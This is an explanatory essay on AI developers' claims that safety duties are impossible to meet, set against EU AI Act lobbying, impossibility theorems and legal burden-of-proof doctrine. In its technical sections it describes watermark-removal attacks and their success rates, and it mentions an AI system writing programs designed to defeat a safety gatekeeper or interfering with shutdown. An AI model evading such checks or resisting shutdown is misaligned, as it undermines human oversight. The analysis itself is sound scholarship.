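# Infeasibility Defenses in AI Safety and the Duty to Try First

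## What an infeasibility defense is and why AI developers raise it

An infeasibility defense is an argument that a duty should not bind, or that breaching it should be excused, because the required measure is impossible. AI developers raise it against safety requirements to remove something a model has learned, explain the model's behavior, keep it under reliable human oversight, or guarantee that they can shut it down. Some of these claims of impossibility are true, but others are true only of a stricter requirement than the one under discussion, as in an exchange from early 2025.

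The European Union was then drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the second draft, developers would name a contact point for copyright holders and let them lodge complaints, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A group of developers objected in a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German government in February 2025, according to *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in Germany's lobbying register, the Lobbyregister. The companies thought the complaints process resembled a take-down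 request for training data. They wrote that copyright holders should opt out beforehand and that a later complaint could not replace an opt-out, because "there is no way to remove data from already-trained models".

The drafters kept the complaints process anyway. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still listed it among the measures, and Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains that complaints would concern a company's failure to keep its copyright commitments under the code. A company can often settle such a complaint by correcting the program that collects web pages for training, without changing a trained model. So even if the companies were right about trained models, they had no argument against a contact point. Their worry had some basis, since an author whose book is already in the training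 data will probably want it removed, and the final code says little about the remedy except that companies should act diligently and within a reasonable time. But if the drafters had accepted the companies' claim, copyright holders would have lost their place to complain because of a technical limit that has little to do with receiving complaints.

### Lobbying, exemptions and excuses

The companies' paper was lobbying, meant to shape the text of a duty that did not exist yet. This use of the defense has the widest effect, because a success removes the duty for every developer. It is also the easiest, because nobody cross-examines the speaker. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft code "unworkable and infeasible" in February 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI code of practice is infeasible* (2025). When Meta refused to sign the finished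 code that July, Kaplan complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go far beyond the AI Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Those objections concern the code's legal basis and would stand even if every measure in it were easy to carry out.

Lobbyists who argue that a requirement is infeasible sometimes get part of what they ask for. A separate EU code covers marking AI-generated content so that software can recognize a synthetic image or recording. Its second draft made two techniques optional: fingerprinting, which stores a compact signature of each output for later comparison, and logging, which keeps a record of outputs. The drafters wanted to keep every measure technically feasible, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice*. The software trade body BSA (2026) was still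 concerned about technical feasibility and asked for more realistic obligations. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the final code nonetheless requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

A developer who asks for an exemption accepts the duty but asks for more time or to be excused in a particular case. The EU granted extra time to a whole class of developers in July 2026. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers conceded that the technical standards meant to show developers of high-risk AI (systems in sensitive uses such as hiring) how to comply were late, and that this had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The European Commission, the EU's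 executive, had proposed to start the countdown to compliance only once it had confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament and Council both refused and wrote fixed dates into the law. The extra time therefore ends on those dates even if the tools are still unavailable.

The third use is to excuse a past breach. A regulator or court considering a violation, as in the complaints about ChatGPT's errors about real people, asks what the developer could have done at the time. Companies can also apply this reasoning to their own promises, which is one way to read Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy.

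The distinction between these uses matters because evidence that is sufficient for one may be useless for another. The lack of a working method today is a decent reason for a delay but a poor reason for removing the duty, since a method may exist next year. It excuses a past breach only if the developer could not have avoided the breach some other way, such as by holding the model back.

### How the wording of a duty decides what the defense can do

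Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the source of the marking duty, imposes an absolute duty followed by a qualified one. Its first sentence, as printed in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, says that providers "shall ensure" that outputs carry a machine-readable mark and that others can detect them as artificial. This sentence requires a result and allows no excuse. The next sentence requires the technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is roughly what the field accepts as good practice. A provider whose watermark fails under heavy editing can appeal to that qualification, but one that marks nothing cannot, at least on the wording alone.

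Whether the defense succeeds then depends on who measures feasibility, and against what standard. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties (2026) treat technical feasibility as objective, meaning that it does not vary with a provider's resources and capabilities. A small company therefore cannot argue that it lacks engineers. But no provider has to use a solution that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. The Commission bases its definition of the state of the art on consolidated findings and does not necessarily include the latest research still at an experimental stage. Providers must keep adapting as the technology improves, so a defense that once succeeded can later fail.

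The guidelines also make one feasibility exception to the duty that the article states absolutely. Content that a system generates in real time and that nobody records, as in a video game or virtual reality, may go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed to it know that it is artificial. The Commission added this exception, which is not in the article's text, along with a substitute measure (a safeguard that replaces the infeasible one), which is to tell the user. Absolute duties tend to acquire exceptions when someone has to apply them, but a developer who counts on that is relying on an official's goodwill rather than the law's text.

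A duty of effort requires developers to work toward a result but not to achieve it. The second draft of the general-purpose AI code called for "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training data so closely that it may reproduce passages from it. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, companies objected to that measure and asked for "reasonable efforts" instead of "best efforts" in a neighboring measure about opt-outs. According to Slaughter and May, the third draft called for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model memorizes copyrighted material and repeatedly reproduces it. Many other parties commented on the draft, so the companies may not have caused the change. The new wording still matters because it lets a developer stop earlier than "best efforts" would, when there may be more it could have done.

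A developer under a pure duty of effort hardly needs an infeasibility defense, because trying hard enough counts as compliance even if the attempt fails. But many rules combine duties of effort and result. The European Union's 2026 amendments ban the sale of AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Sincere effort with no measurable effect would fail that test.

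### Training, weights and the four measures

Current AI models consist mostly of weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these as numbers that scale the signals passing between the units of a neural network and so determine how an input becomes an output. During training, a program feeds the model a huge amount of data, repeatedly measuring how far its output falls short of the desired one and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. No engineer chooses the individual values. What a model learns from one document usually has no separate location in the weights, because it mixes with what the model learned from millions of others.

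That is why unlearning, removing a particular ability or the influence of particular data from a trained model, is hard. The most direct method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which costs about as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but experts dispute whether these remove the material or only hide it.

Interpretability research explains a model's behavior from its internal workings, for instance by finding which internal signals led it to refuse a request. Developers can see every number in a model as it runs, but it is hard to turn billions of numbers into an explanation that is both correct and understandable to a person.

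Oversight means that people can follow what an AI system does, notice problems and intervene. The AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight gets harder as systems act faster, produce more than anyone can read, and work in large groups.

Shutdown means stopping a system and keeping it stopped. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can do this by cutting power or access, provided someone notices the need and the system does not interfere. Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, they can run copies on computers the developer does not control. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and attributed this partly to the influence of stakeholders, including AI companies.

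### Why these claims are hard to judge

The developer of a model knows more than anyone else about what is feasible with it, because its staff know the training data, which experiments failed and which ones nobody ran. The developer also gains if others believe that a costly measure is impossible. The claim may still be true, but a regulator usually hears it from the party with the best evidence and the strongest reason to present it selectively. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had lobbied to weaken the general-purpose code and had enjoyed structural advantages from early on. The groups have an agenda too, though their conclusion would surprise few people in Brussels.

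The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* shows how the gap in knowledge can persist. The companies that called some measures technically infeasible also wanted to replace descriptions of all their tests and results with a general statement. They called giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals a "red line" and wanted to limit them to sending inputs and reading outputs. Their reasons, security and trade secrets, are serious. But an evaluator restricted in that way can hardly check whether data is impossible to remove from the weights, so a developer that wants officials to believe such a claim has to give someone a way to test it.

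An official who rules on an infeasibility claim can make two mistakes. Accepting a false claim leaves a harm unaddressed, and the people who suffer it had no part in the decision. This mistake tends to go unnoticed, because developers freed from the duty have less reason to look for the method that would prove the claim false. Rejecting a true claim punishes people for failing to do the impossible, and it may drive a useful product off the market or teach companies to fake compliance. That mistake is easier to spot because the affected company will complain.

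How sure the official needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *A* the harm from accepting it if it is false, and *R* the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting does less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*A* is smaller than *pR*, that is, when *p* exceeds *A*/(*A* + *R*). If wrongly accepting is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting, the official should accept only when more than 80 percent sure. Nobody can know these figures precisely, but the formula explains why evidence that is good enough to excuse a missing watermark in a video game may be far too weak to excuse a missing shutdown mechanism.

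Critics of AI rules can reasonably argue that some rules depend on unsolved research problems. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that even if cost were no issue, perhaps no amount of manual work could keep future AI systems in compliance, because the systems are too large and change too quickly. A system may no longer exist by the time human assessors finish assessing it. Some of the automated methods that would replace manual assessment do not exist yet. For example, confirming facts about a supplier's training data without seeing the data is still an open problem. A legislative deadline cannot ensure that such a method will exist in time, and fining developers for lacking it does not show them how to build it. Marino and Lane conclude that the research needs investment, and they do not call for dropping the rules.

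Others answer that technology must follow the law. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that companies must prove their services are safe for citizens in order to operate in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The best argument for this view is that nobody has to release a model. Most safety duties can be read as requiring developers to comply or stay off the market, and developers can always keep an unreleased model off the market. If companies could escape a duty by showing that their product cannot meet it, those with the least controllable products would have the fewest duties.

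The disagreement is over whether a developer can comply by holding a model back. That is plausible for a new model with grave risks, but much less convincing when the harm is small and the product is useful. Holding the model back is no longer an option once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, although one can still ask why the developer released them.

Whoever judges such a claim should first establish exactly what it says, since asking what the duty required resolved the dispute over the contact point. The next step is to establish the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The record of earlier impossibility claims gives a starting estimate of how far to trust a new one. The judge can then compare the developer's work with the best available technique, meaning the most effective method shown to work at a tolerable cost, and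 examine prior effort, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time the developer spent before giving up. The judge should ask last whether the developer caused the difficulty, because that question arises only if the difficulty is real. The answers will differ for unlearning, interpretability, oversight and shutdown, and the judge needs them before deciding whether the developer gets more time, a substitute measure or a refusal.

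## Stating exactly what is claimed to be impossible

The companies that objected to the EU's draft code claimed that removing data from trained models was impossible, but their claim was too vague to test. Retraining without the data would remove it, so they presumably meant that no cheaper method works, or that a retrained model counts as a different model. They also did not say how thorough the removal had to be. Stopping a model from reciting chapters of a novel is far easier than erasing every effect the novel had on the weights.

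To make a claim of impossibility testable, the developer has to specify the safety measure, the level of performance, the system, who would do the work, the deadline and the cost. Without these details, the developer can change what it meant whenever someone challenges the claim. If a researcher removes the data from a small model, the developer can answer that it meant large ones. If the researcher succeeds on a large model, the developer can answer that the method costs too much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that claims that an AI system has general intelligence are undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker specifies the tasks, the measure of performance and the resources available.

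### Five kinds of claim

"It can't be done" can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence. The table applies them to a demand that a developer remove a book from a trained model.

| Kind of claim | What the developer means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically impossible | No method could ever do it | A proof, plus reasons to think that its assumptions fit this model and this duty |
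| Beyond the state of the art | No known method does it well enough today | Dated results from the best known methods on this model or a similar one |
| Too costly | A method works but costs more than the duty can justify | An itemized estimate for the cheapest working method, and a comparison with the benefit |
| Impossible for one firm acting alone | Others control something essential, such as copies of the model that they have downloaded | The name of whoever controls it, and a record of asking them |
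| Impossible for this system as built | Earlier design choices block the removal | Design records, and a comparison with a design that would have allowed it |

Developers may have good evidence for one of these claims and state another. An engineer's failure with three methods is evidence about the state of the art, but a lobbyist may report that the task is impossible. The difference matters because a claim about the state of the art stops being true when somebody publishes a better method, whereas a proof holds for as long as its assumptions fit.

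A developer who claims that a measure costs too much concedes that it works, and needs to give a figure for that particular measure. Marino and Lane cite one estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Both figures cover many duties at once, so an official can't use them to decide whether one of those duties is too expensive.

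A company that makes either of the last two claims in the table also concedes something. If it says it cannot act alone, as developers say of the highest levels of security, it implies that others could help solve the problem. If it blames its system's design, it admits that a different system could have complied.

### A limit on explanations

A mathematical proof would settle the matter permanently, so this section examines one in detail. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function *f* that turns each input into an output. An explanation is a second function, *g*, that approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*g*), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *g*. The error of an explanation is the distance between its outputs and the system's, either on average or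 on the worst input.

Let κ(δ) be the length in bits of the shortest explanation of *f* whose error is at most δ. Suppose a regulator demands an explanation of at most *k* bits with an error of at most δ. If *k* is smaller than κ(δ), nobody can comply, because every explanation that accurate is longer than *k* bits. This follows from the definition of κ, which does not specify how large κ is for a real system. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, although Rao gives approximations for common types of model. A developer that relies on this limit still has to estimate κ for its own system.

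Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem adds that any explanation *g* significantly simpler than the system *f* must give a different output for at least one input. "Significantly simpler" means that *K*(*g*) is less than *K*(*f*) − *c*, where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the system. If *g* matched *f* on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would be as simple as *g*. But the proof establishes only one wrong input. The theorem therefore allows an explanation that is wrong about one loan application in a million, which most regulators would gladly accept.

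Larger errors are unavoidable for some systems, as a small example shows. Suppose a system reads ten yes-or-no answers and replies yes or no. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible systems. Suppose also that a regulator wants an explanation of at most 100 bits that predicts at least three-quarters of the replies. By Rao's counting argument, fewer than 2¹⁰¹ (about 2.5 × 10³⁰) explanations are that short. Each is accurate enough for at most a fraction e⁻¹²⁸ (about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁶) of the possible systems. Multiplying these two numbers shows that fewer than one system in 10²⁵ has an explanation that meets the regulator's standard. The demand is impossible to meet for all the others, though a list of all 1,024 replies, which takes about 1,024 bits, would explain any of them perfectly.

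Rao states the general version of this result for explanations almost as long as the full list of replies, but the counting argument works only up to about 18 percent of that length. That is enough for the 100-bit example. A developer who cites a theorem should check details like this, because a regulator's expert might check them too.

Suppose the system replies yes whenever at least six of the ten answers are yes. This system is one of the rare exceptions, because the previous sentence explains it perfectly. Rao proves more generally that any system simple enough to fit within the limit has an explanation with no error. Developers choose how to build an AI system rather than picking one at random from the 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities, so they can choose to build a simple one, though it may be less capable. Rao accepts this. The paper concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted capabilities,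 explanations that people understand and negligible error all at once, and it lists limiting model complexity as one way to resolve the conflict.

### A limit on watermarks

How far a proof applies to real systems can depend on a single assumption, as research on watermarking shows. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a model adds to its output so that a detector can recognize it later. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under certain conditions.

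The proof assumes the attacker has two tools. One checks whether a text is still a good response to the original prompt, and the other makes small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. The attacker keeps changing the text and rejects every change that makes it worse. Zhang and colleagues also assume that these changes fairly quickly produce a text with no trace of the original. If so, the attacker ends up with a good text and no watermark. They tried the attack on three text watermarks and removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality.

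*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions and got a different result. After hundreds of changes to a text, language models could still tell in every case which of two originals it came from, so the text was drifting much more slowly than the proof requires. The best automatic judge of quality was right only about 77 percent of the time. On average the attacks removed the watermark in 26 percent of cases, and in about 10 percent once people excluded the texts whose quality had suffered. The proof was valid, but its assumptions did not hold in these tests. They may hold now. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since early 2025. Anyone who relies on the 10 percent figure should repeat the experiment with current models.

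A newer limit does not assume that the attacker has these two tools. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, studied watermarks that hide a secret string of bits in the output. Once an attacker can change more than half of those bits, no such watermark can reliably reveal the tampering without also flagging unmarked content. This is because an attacker who decides by coin toss whether to flip each bit produces pure noise, which a detector cannot tell from the noise in unmarked content. The paper also shows what developers can achieve, by constructing schemes that work at every rate of change below half.

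The same researchers found that cropping and resizing an image erased one recent watermark by changing about half of its hidden bits. For a company that uses that watermark, the experiment is worse news than the theorem. But the experiment tested only one design, and the theorem doesn't rule out another in which cropping changes fewer bits.

### Deciding whether a program is safe

Some of the broadest impossibility claims in AI safety rest on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as harming people.

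*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies this reasoning to an AI system far more intelligent than any human. Suppose a checker could always report correctly whether a program will harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then harms people. The new program does harm exactly when *T* stops on *I*. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing and Church proved impossible, so no such checker exists.

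This argument assumes that the AI system can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one way to harm people. Under these assumptions, Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no single checker can always finish and be right about every program. The proof does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a competent programmer can verify in a minute that a program is harmless if it only prints the date and stops.

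Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs, for example in train scheduling, but they argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. They may be right about what restricted systems can do, but their proof does not support that judgment.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They want developers to build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards. In one of their designs, a filter checks every output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This works for any model that is guaranteed to stop, which a limit on the number of steps ensures. An AI agent, which runs a model repeatedly in a loop,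 needs a limit on the whole loop. Someone still has to write a test that recognizes unacceptable outputs, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that such a check holds only for one fixed system and may take an impractical amount of computing. Once systems can rewrite themselves, no algorithm can decide in general whether they will still be safe after the next change. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behavior can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is a good reason to require a new check after every significant change, but the conclusion seems too strong, because the proof again shows only that no method works for all possible systems. For example, if a system can rewrite everything except its output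 filter, whatever the filter guarantees will survive every rewrite.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), the most careful recent treatment, considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run programs that an AI assistant has written. If the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no method of checking evidence can clear every safe program. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true.

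A gatekeeper can refuse to run that program, since nobody needs it. In Pérez-Acle's precise version of this idea, the gatekeeper does not have to classify every program and can instead use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. A time limit also makes every rule checkable, although a checker that is always right will need almost all of that time for some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle comes from programs designed to defeat the checker and is not typical of programs in general. That is only partly reassuring, because an AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper has a reason to write such programs.

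### Guarantees and measured reductions of risk

Developers who cite these theorems can easily refute a guarantee that nobody asked for. Article 13 of the AI Act, as Rao quotes it, requires explanations that let users "interpret the system's output". Rao suggests that this may conflict with keeping a complex system accurate. But Rao's theorems are about simplified copies of an entire system, and a bank clerk can interpret one credit score without such a copy. Rao also proves that explanations covering only the cases close to a given input are, on average, at least as accurate as equally simple ones that cover all inputs.

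Strict definitions cause the same problem elsewhere. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that an AI system that is accurate and trusted cannot also match human reasoning on every task. By "accurate" they mean that the system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, so their theorem is no defense against a rule that tolerates one false claim in ten thousand. The title of *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is much stronger than its results, which the paper describes as "conditional obstructions" that trade one desirable property off against others.

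Regulators make the opposite mistake when they demand a guarantee where a measured reduction of risk would do. Rao's example is a rule that requires "full explainability" without saying how much error is acceptable. A rule that required watermarks nobody could ever remove would be just as bad, and a developer could truthfully answer that it was impossible. Zhang and colleagues point out that weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes, are still useful because they can help keep AI-generated text out of training data and make misinformation more expensive to produce. A regulator could list the edits that a watermark has to survive, the share of edited images that a detector must still recognize as marked, and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. A developer who missed those targets could not use the impossibility of perfect watermarks as a defense.

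Sometimes a regulator has good reason to want more than a reduction, because an average success rate can understate what a determined attacker can do. If each attempt to remove a watermark succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If such odds are unacceptable, as with a shutdown mechanism, the regulator should ask how often a skilled attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. It could also insist on a system simple enough for someone to prove that it has the required property, even if that system is less capable.

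In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proposes a useful format for impossibility results, in which each result gives a computable boundary, the penalty for crossing it, and a rule for what to build instead. Guo's main example is a limit on how many reasoning steps a model can carry out reliably by itself, which developers can get around by giving the model outside tools. A developer who cites an impossibility theorem should likewise be able to say what it could build instead.

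### A claim before and after rewriting

The companies' claim about trained models might look like this once a developer has filled in the details. The figures are invented.

Before:

> There is no way to remove data from already-trained models.

After:

> As of 1 December 2026, the company's engineers cannot remove a named book from version 3 of its model by any published method except retraining. The book counts as removed if an outside tester with access to the weights and €50,000 of computing power can recover less than 1 percent of its text, and the model keeps at least 98 percent of its score on agreed tests. The engineers tried four methods, and the best left 9 percent of the text recoverable. Retraining without the book would work but would take four months and cost €60 million. This claim does not cover future models, filters that stop the model from reproducing the book, or complaints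 about how the company collects data.

The new version makes one claim about the state of the art and another about cost, and critics can challenge them separately. A researcher can refute the first by getting the recoverable text below 1 percent without damaging the model, and an accountant can dispute the second. The company has also conceded that retraining works, so a regulator can ask it to leave the book out of its next model, which it was going to train anyway.

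## Who must prove impossibility, and with what evidence

Even a precise claim can leave a regulator unsure whether it is true. The company in the last example tried four ways of removing a book from its model, but a critic may name a fifth that nobody has tested. The burden of proof determines who loses if the regulator remains unsure. Lawyers divide this burden in two. A party with the burden of production loses unless it offers some evidence, and a party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge is still undecided after hearing all the evidence.

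Concert-hall owners, builders, taxpayers and governments have all told courts that they could not do what the law required. The courts' answers differ, partly because a successful excuse has different consequences in each field.

### Contracts

In May 1861 the owners of a London music hall agreed to let it for four concerts that summer. An accidental fire destroyed the hall on 11 June, six days before the first concert, according to the case report on Trans-Lex, a commercial law database. The hirers sued and lost in the Queen's Bench in *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863). Justice Blackburn, quoted in *Taylor and Another v Caldwell and Another*, reasoned that both sides must have known from the start that the concerts needed the hall to go on existing. The contract therefore contained an unwritten condition that excused both sides if the hall was destroyed through no fault of the owners. The owners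 would have had no excuse if they had guaranteed that the hall would exist.

American law later relaxed "impossible" to "impracticable". The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on sales that nearly every US state has adopted. Under the Maine Legislature's *§2-615. Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*, a seller who fails to deliver is not in breach if an unexpected event has made delivery impracticable and the contract rested on the assumption that no such event would happen. Losing money on the deal is usually not enough. According to the drafters' comments, published by the legal education organization CALI, a market shift can be a fair reason to renegotiate even when it is not a legal excuse. A seller who can still deliver part of the goods must divide them among its customers. If the agreed means of delivery fails, the seller must offer a commercially reasonable substitute,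 according to the D.C. Council's printed comment on the neighboring section 2-614.

Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, applies a similar test to all contracts. Its commentary distinguishes "the thing cannot be done" from "I cannot do it", and ordinarily only the first is an excuse. A builder who runs out of money or lacks the skill is in breach if another builder could have finished the job. The European Commission's guidelines on watermarks rely on the same distinction.

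Contract law's impossibility defense helps AI developers less than its generous wording suggests. It can excuse the owner of a rented hall that unexpectedly burns down, but developers have known for years that removing data from a trained model is hard. A company that promises customers it will delete their data from such a model is more like an owner who rents out a hall that has already burned down. The comparison with the unexpected fire favors the developer only when the duty arose after the model was built, because the developer then never accepted the risk.

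### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) hears American employers' challenges to safety citations. The government must first prove that a safety standard applied, the employer did not comply with it, employees had access to the danger, and the employer knew or should have known of the danger. The employer can then plead infeasibility, formerly called the "impossibility defense", according to the National Law Review.

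An appeals court set out the elements of the infeasibility defense when it ruled against Manson Construction, whose employee was working more than six feet above water without fall protection. Under the ruling, published by FindLaw, an employer must show that the prescribed measure was technologically or economically infeasible, either because nobody could install it or because the necessary work could not go on with it in place. The employer must also show that it used another protective measure or that no other measure was feasible.

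Courts once disagreed about whether the government or the employer had to prove its case on alternative protection, and the dispute decided a case. In 1986 OSHRC cancelled a citation against a construction company that had not put up guardrails. It found that guardrails were infeasible and that the government had not proved that any alternative was feasible. OSHRC's *Dun-Par Engineered Form Company* recounts that a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1988 because the employer should have had to prove that other protection was unavailable. When the case came back, the company lost because, as a later OSHRC opinion explains, it had not shown that safety nets and catch platforms were infeasible or unavailable. The opinion expressly leaves open whether nets and platforms are feasible on construction sites in general, so the result changed because the burden of proof had moved to the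 company.

### Contempt of court

A person who disobeys a court order can plead that obeying is impossible. In the leading American case, *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the tax authorities demanded business records from a man named Rylander. He said he had none of them and refused to answer further questions, according to the appeals court decision on Midpage. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could plead a present inability to comply but had to produce evidence of it. He had a constitutional right to stay silent, but his silence did not count as evidence.

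The government has to make its case first. In a later case against a defendant named Chabot, published by FindLaw, it had to establish that the order was valid, that Chabot knew about it, and that Chabot had produced no documents. Chabot had to show an inability to comply only after the government had done this.

At a 1999 hearing of the North Dakota Senate Judiciary Committee on unpaid child support, a speaker explained this arrangement by saying that parents who owe support are in the best position to present evidence of their own finances. The speaker added that a person jailed to compel payment has to "hold the keys to the jail cell". Jailing a parent who has no money will not produce payment, so inability to pay is a good defense to contempt, though it would be a bad defense to a claim for breach of contract and does not cancel the debt.

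Making defendants prove that they could not comply calls for more caution when the aim is to punish past disobedience. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, the Department of Justice argued that a state may require this proof in civil contempt, which aims to secure obedience. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Hicks v. Feiock* (1988), but held that in criminal contempt the prosecution must prove every element of the offense, including ability to comply if the law makes that an element. Similarly, a rule that lets a regulator set daily fines until an AI developer complies can put more of the burden of proof on the developer than a rule that makes non-compliance a crime.

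Rylander also lost an argument by raising it too late. When the tax authorities first asked a court to enforce their demand for the records, he could have disputed that he had them. The Supreme Court did not let him attack the order on that ground later, at the contempt hearing. A developer who believes an order is impossible to follow should say so when the regulator issues it.

### Recovering unlawful state aid

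European Union law has the strictest version of the excuse. When a government gives certain companies a subsidy or tax break that unlawfully distorts competition, the European Commission can order the government to recover the money. The government's only defense for failing to do so is that recovery was absolutely impossible. According to Lexxion's *Judicial Challenges to Recovery of Incompatible State Aid*, governments always plead this defense and rarely succeed.

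France is a typical case. In December 2003 the Commission told it to recover tax exemptions from companies that had taken over struggling firms. France complained that it was hard to identify the recipients, calculate the amounts and coordinate the authorities involved. It sent the Commission a list of 464 companies that owed nothing. Almost four years after the decision, it had recovered no money and issued no payment orders. In *Commission v France* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a government must take real steps to recover the money and propose other ways of doing so, not merely report its difficulties. The court also described most of the difficulties as internal ones that the French authorities had caused themselves.

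One part of the French excuse did succeed. Before the trial, the Commission accepted that recovery was impossible for 1991 to 1993, because the tax records no longer existed and nobody could identify the recipients. So the standard can be met, but the evidence has to cover each part of the duty separately.

A party claiming impossibility must have taken real steps to comply, but those steps are not always enough. The Court ruled against Bulgaria in November 2025 over swaps of state forest for private forest at artificial prices. Bulgaria had hired an expert to value the land and had issued recovery orders, but the Court held that it had to get the money back, and it had not done so by the deadline. According to Lexxion, Bulgaria said its expert could not find comparable land sales. The Commission had offered other methods, however, including simply cancelling the swaps. The case was not clear-cut,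 since the Court's own adviser had concluded that the Commission had not proved its case, according to MLex's *EU Commission didn't show Bulgaria failed to recover aid, court opinion says* (2025).

The most useful judgment for AI regulators concerns a case in which the Commission itself relied on impossibility. It had decided not to make Italy recover the money from a property tax exemption, because Italy's tax and land databases did not show which buildings their owners had used commercially. A private Montessori school that competed with the exempt institutions challenged this decision. In its 2018 judgment, available on BAILII, the Court of Justice confirmed that in EU law "no one is obliged to do the impossible". But the difficulties must be real, and there must be no other method of recovering even part of the money. The Commission had examined only the first condition. A lower court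 had rejected the challenge because the school had not shown that another method existed. The Court of Justice held that this was an error, because recovery is the rule and whoever departs from it must justify the exception.

The European Commission then had to assess the alternatives it had not examined before. *Commission Decision (EU) 2023/2103* (2023) goes through them one at a time: later tax declarations, certificates and declarations from the owners themselves, on-site inspections, and records such as licenses and food inspections. Italy judged each method by whether it could do the whole task alone, which made them all look useless. It argued, for example, that inspections in almost 8,000 municipalities would take extremely long and would show how owners use a building now rather than how they used it years ago. The Commission agreed that several of these sources were insufficient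 alone, but found that a later declaration could identify likely recipients and an inspection could then uncover old accounts.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

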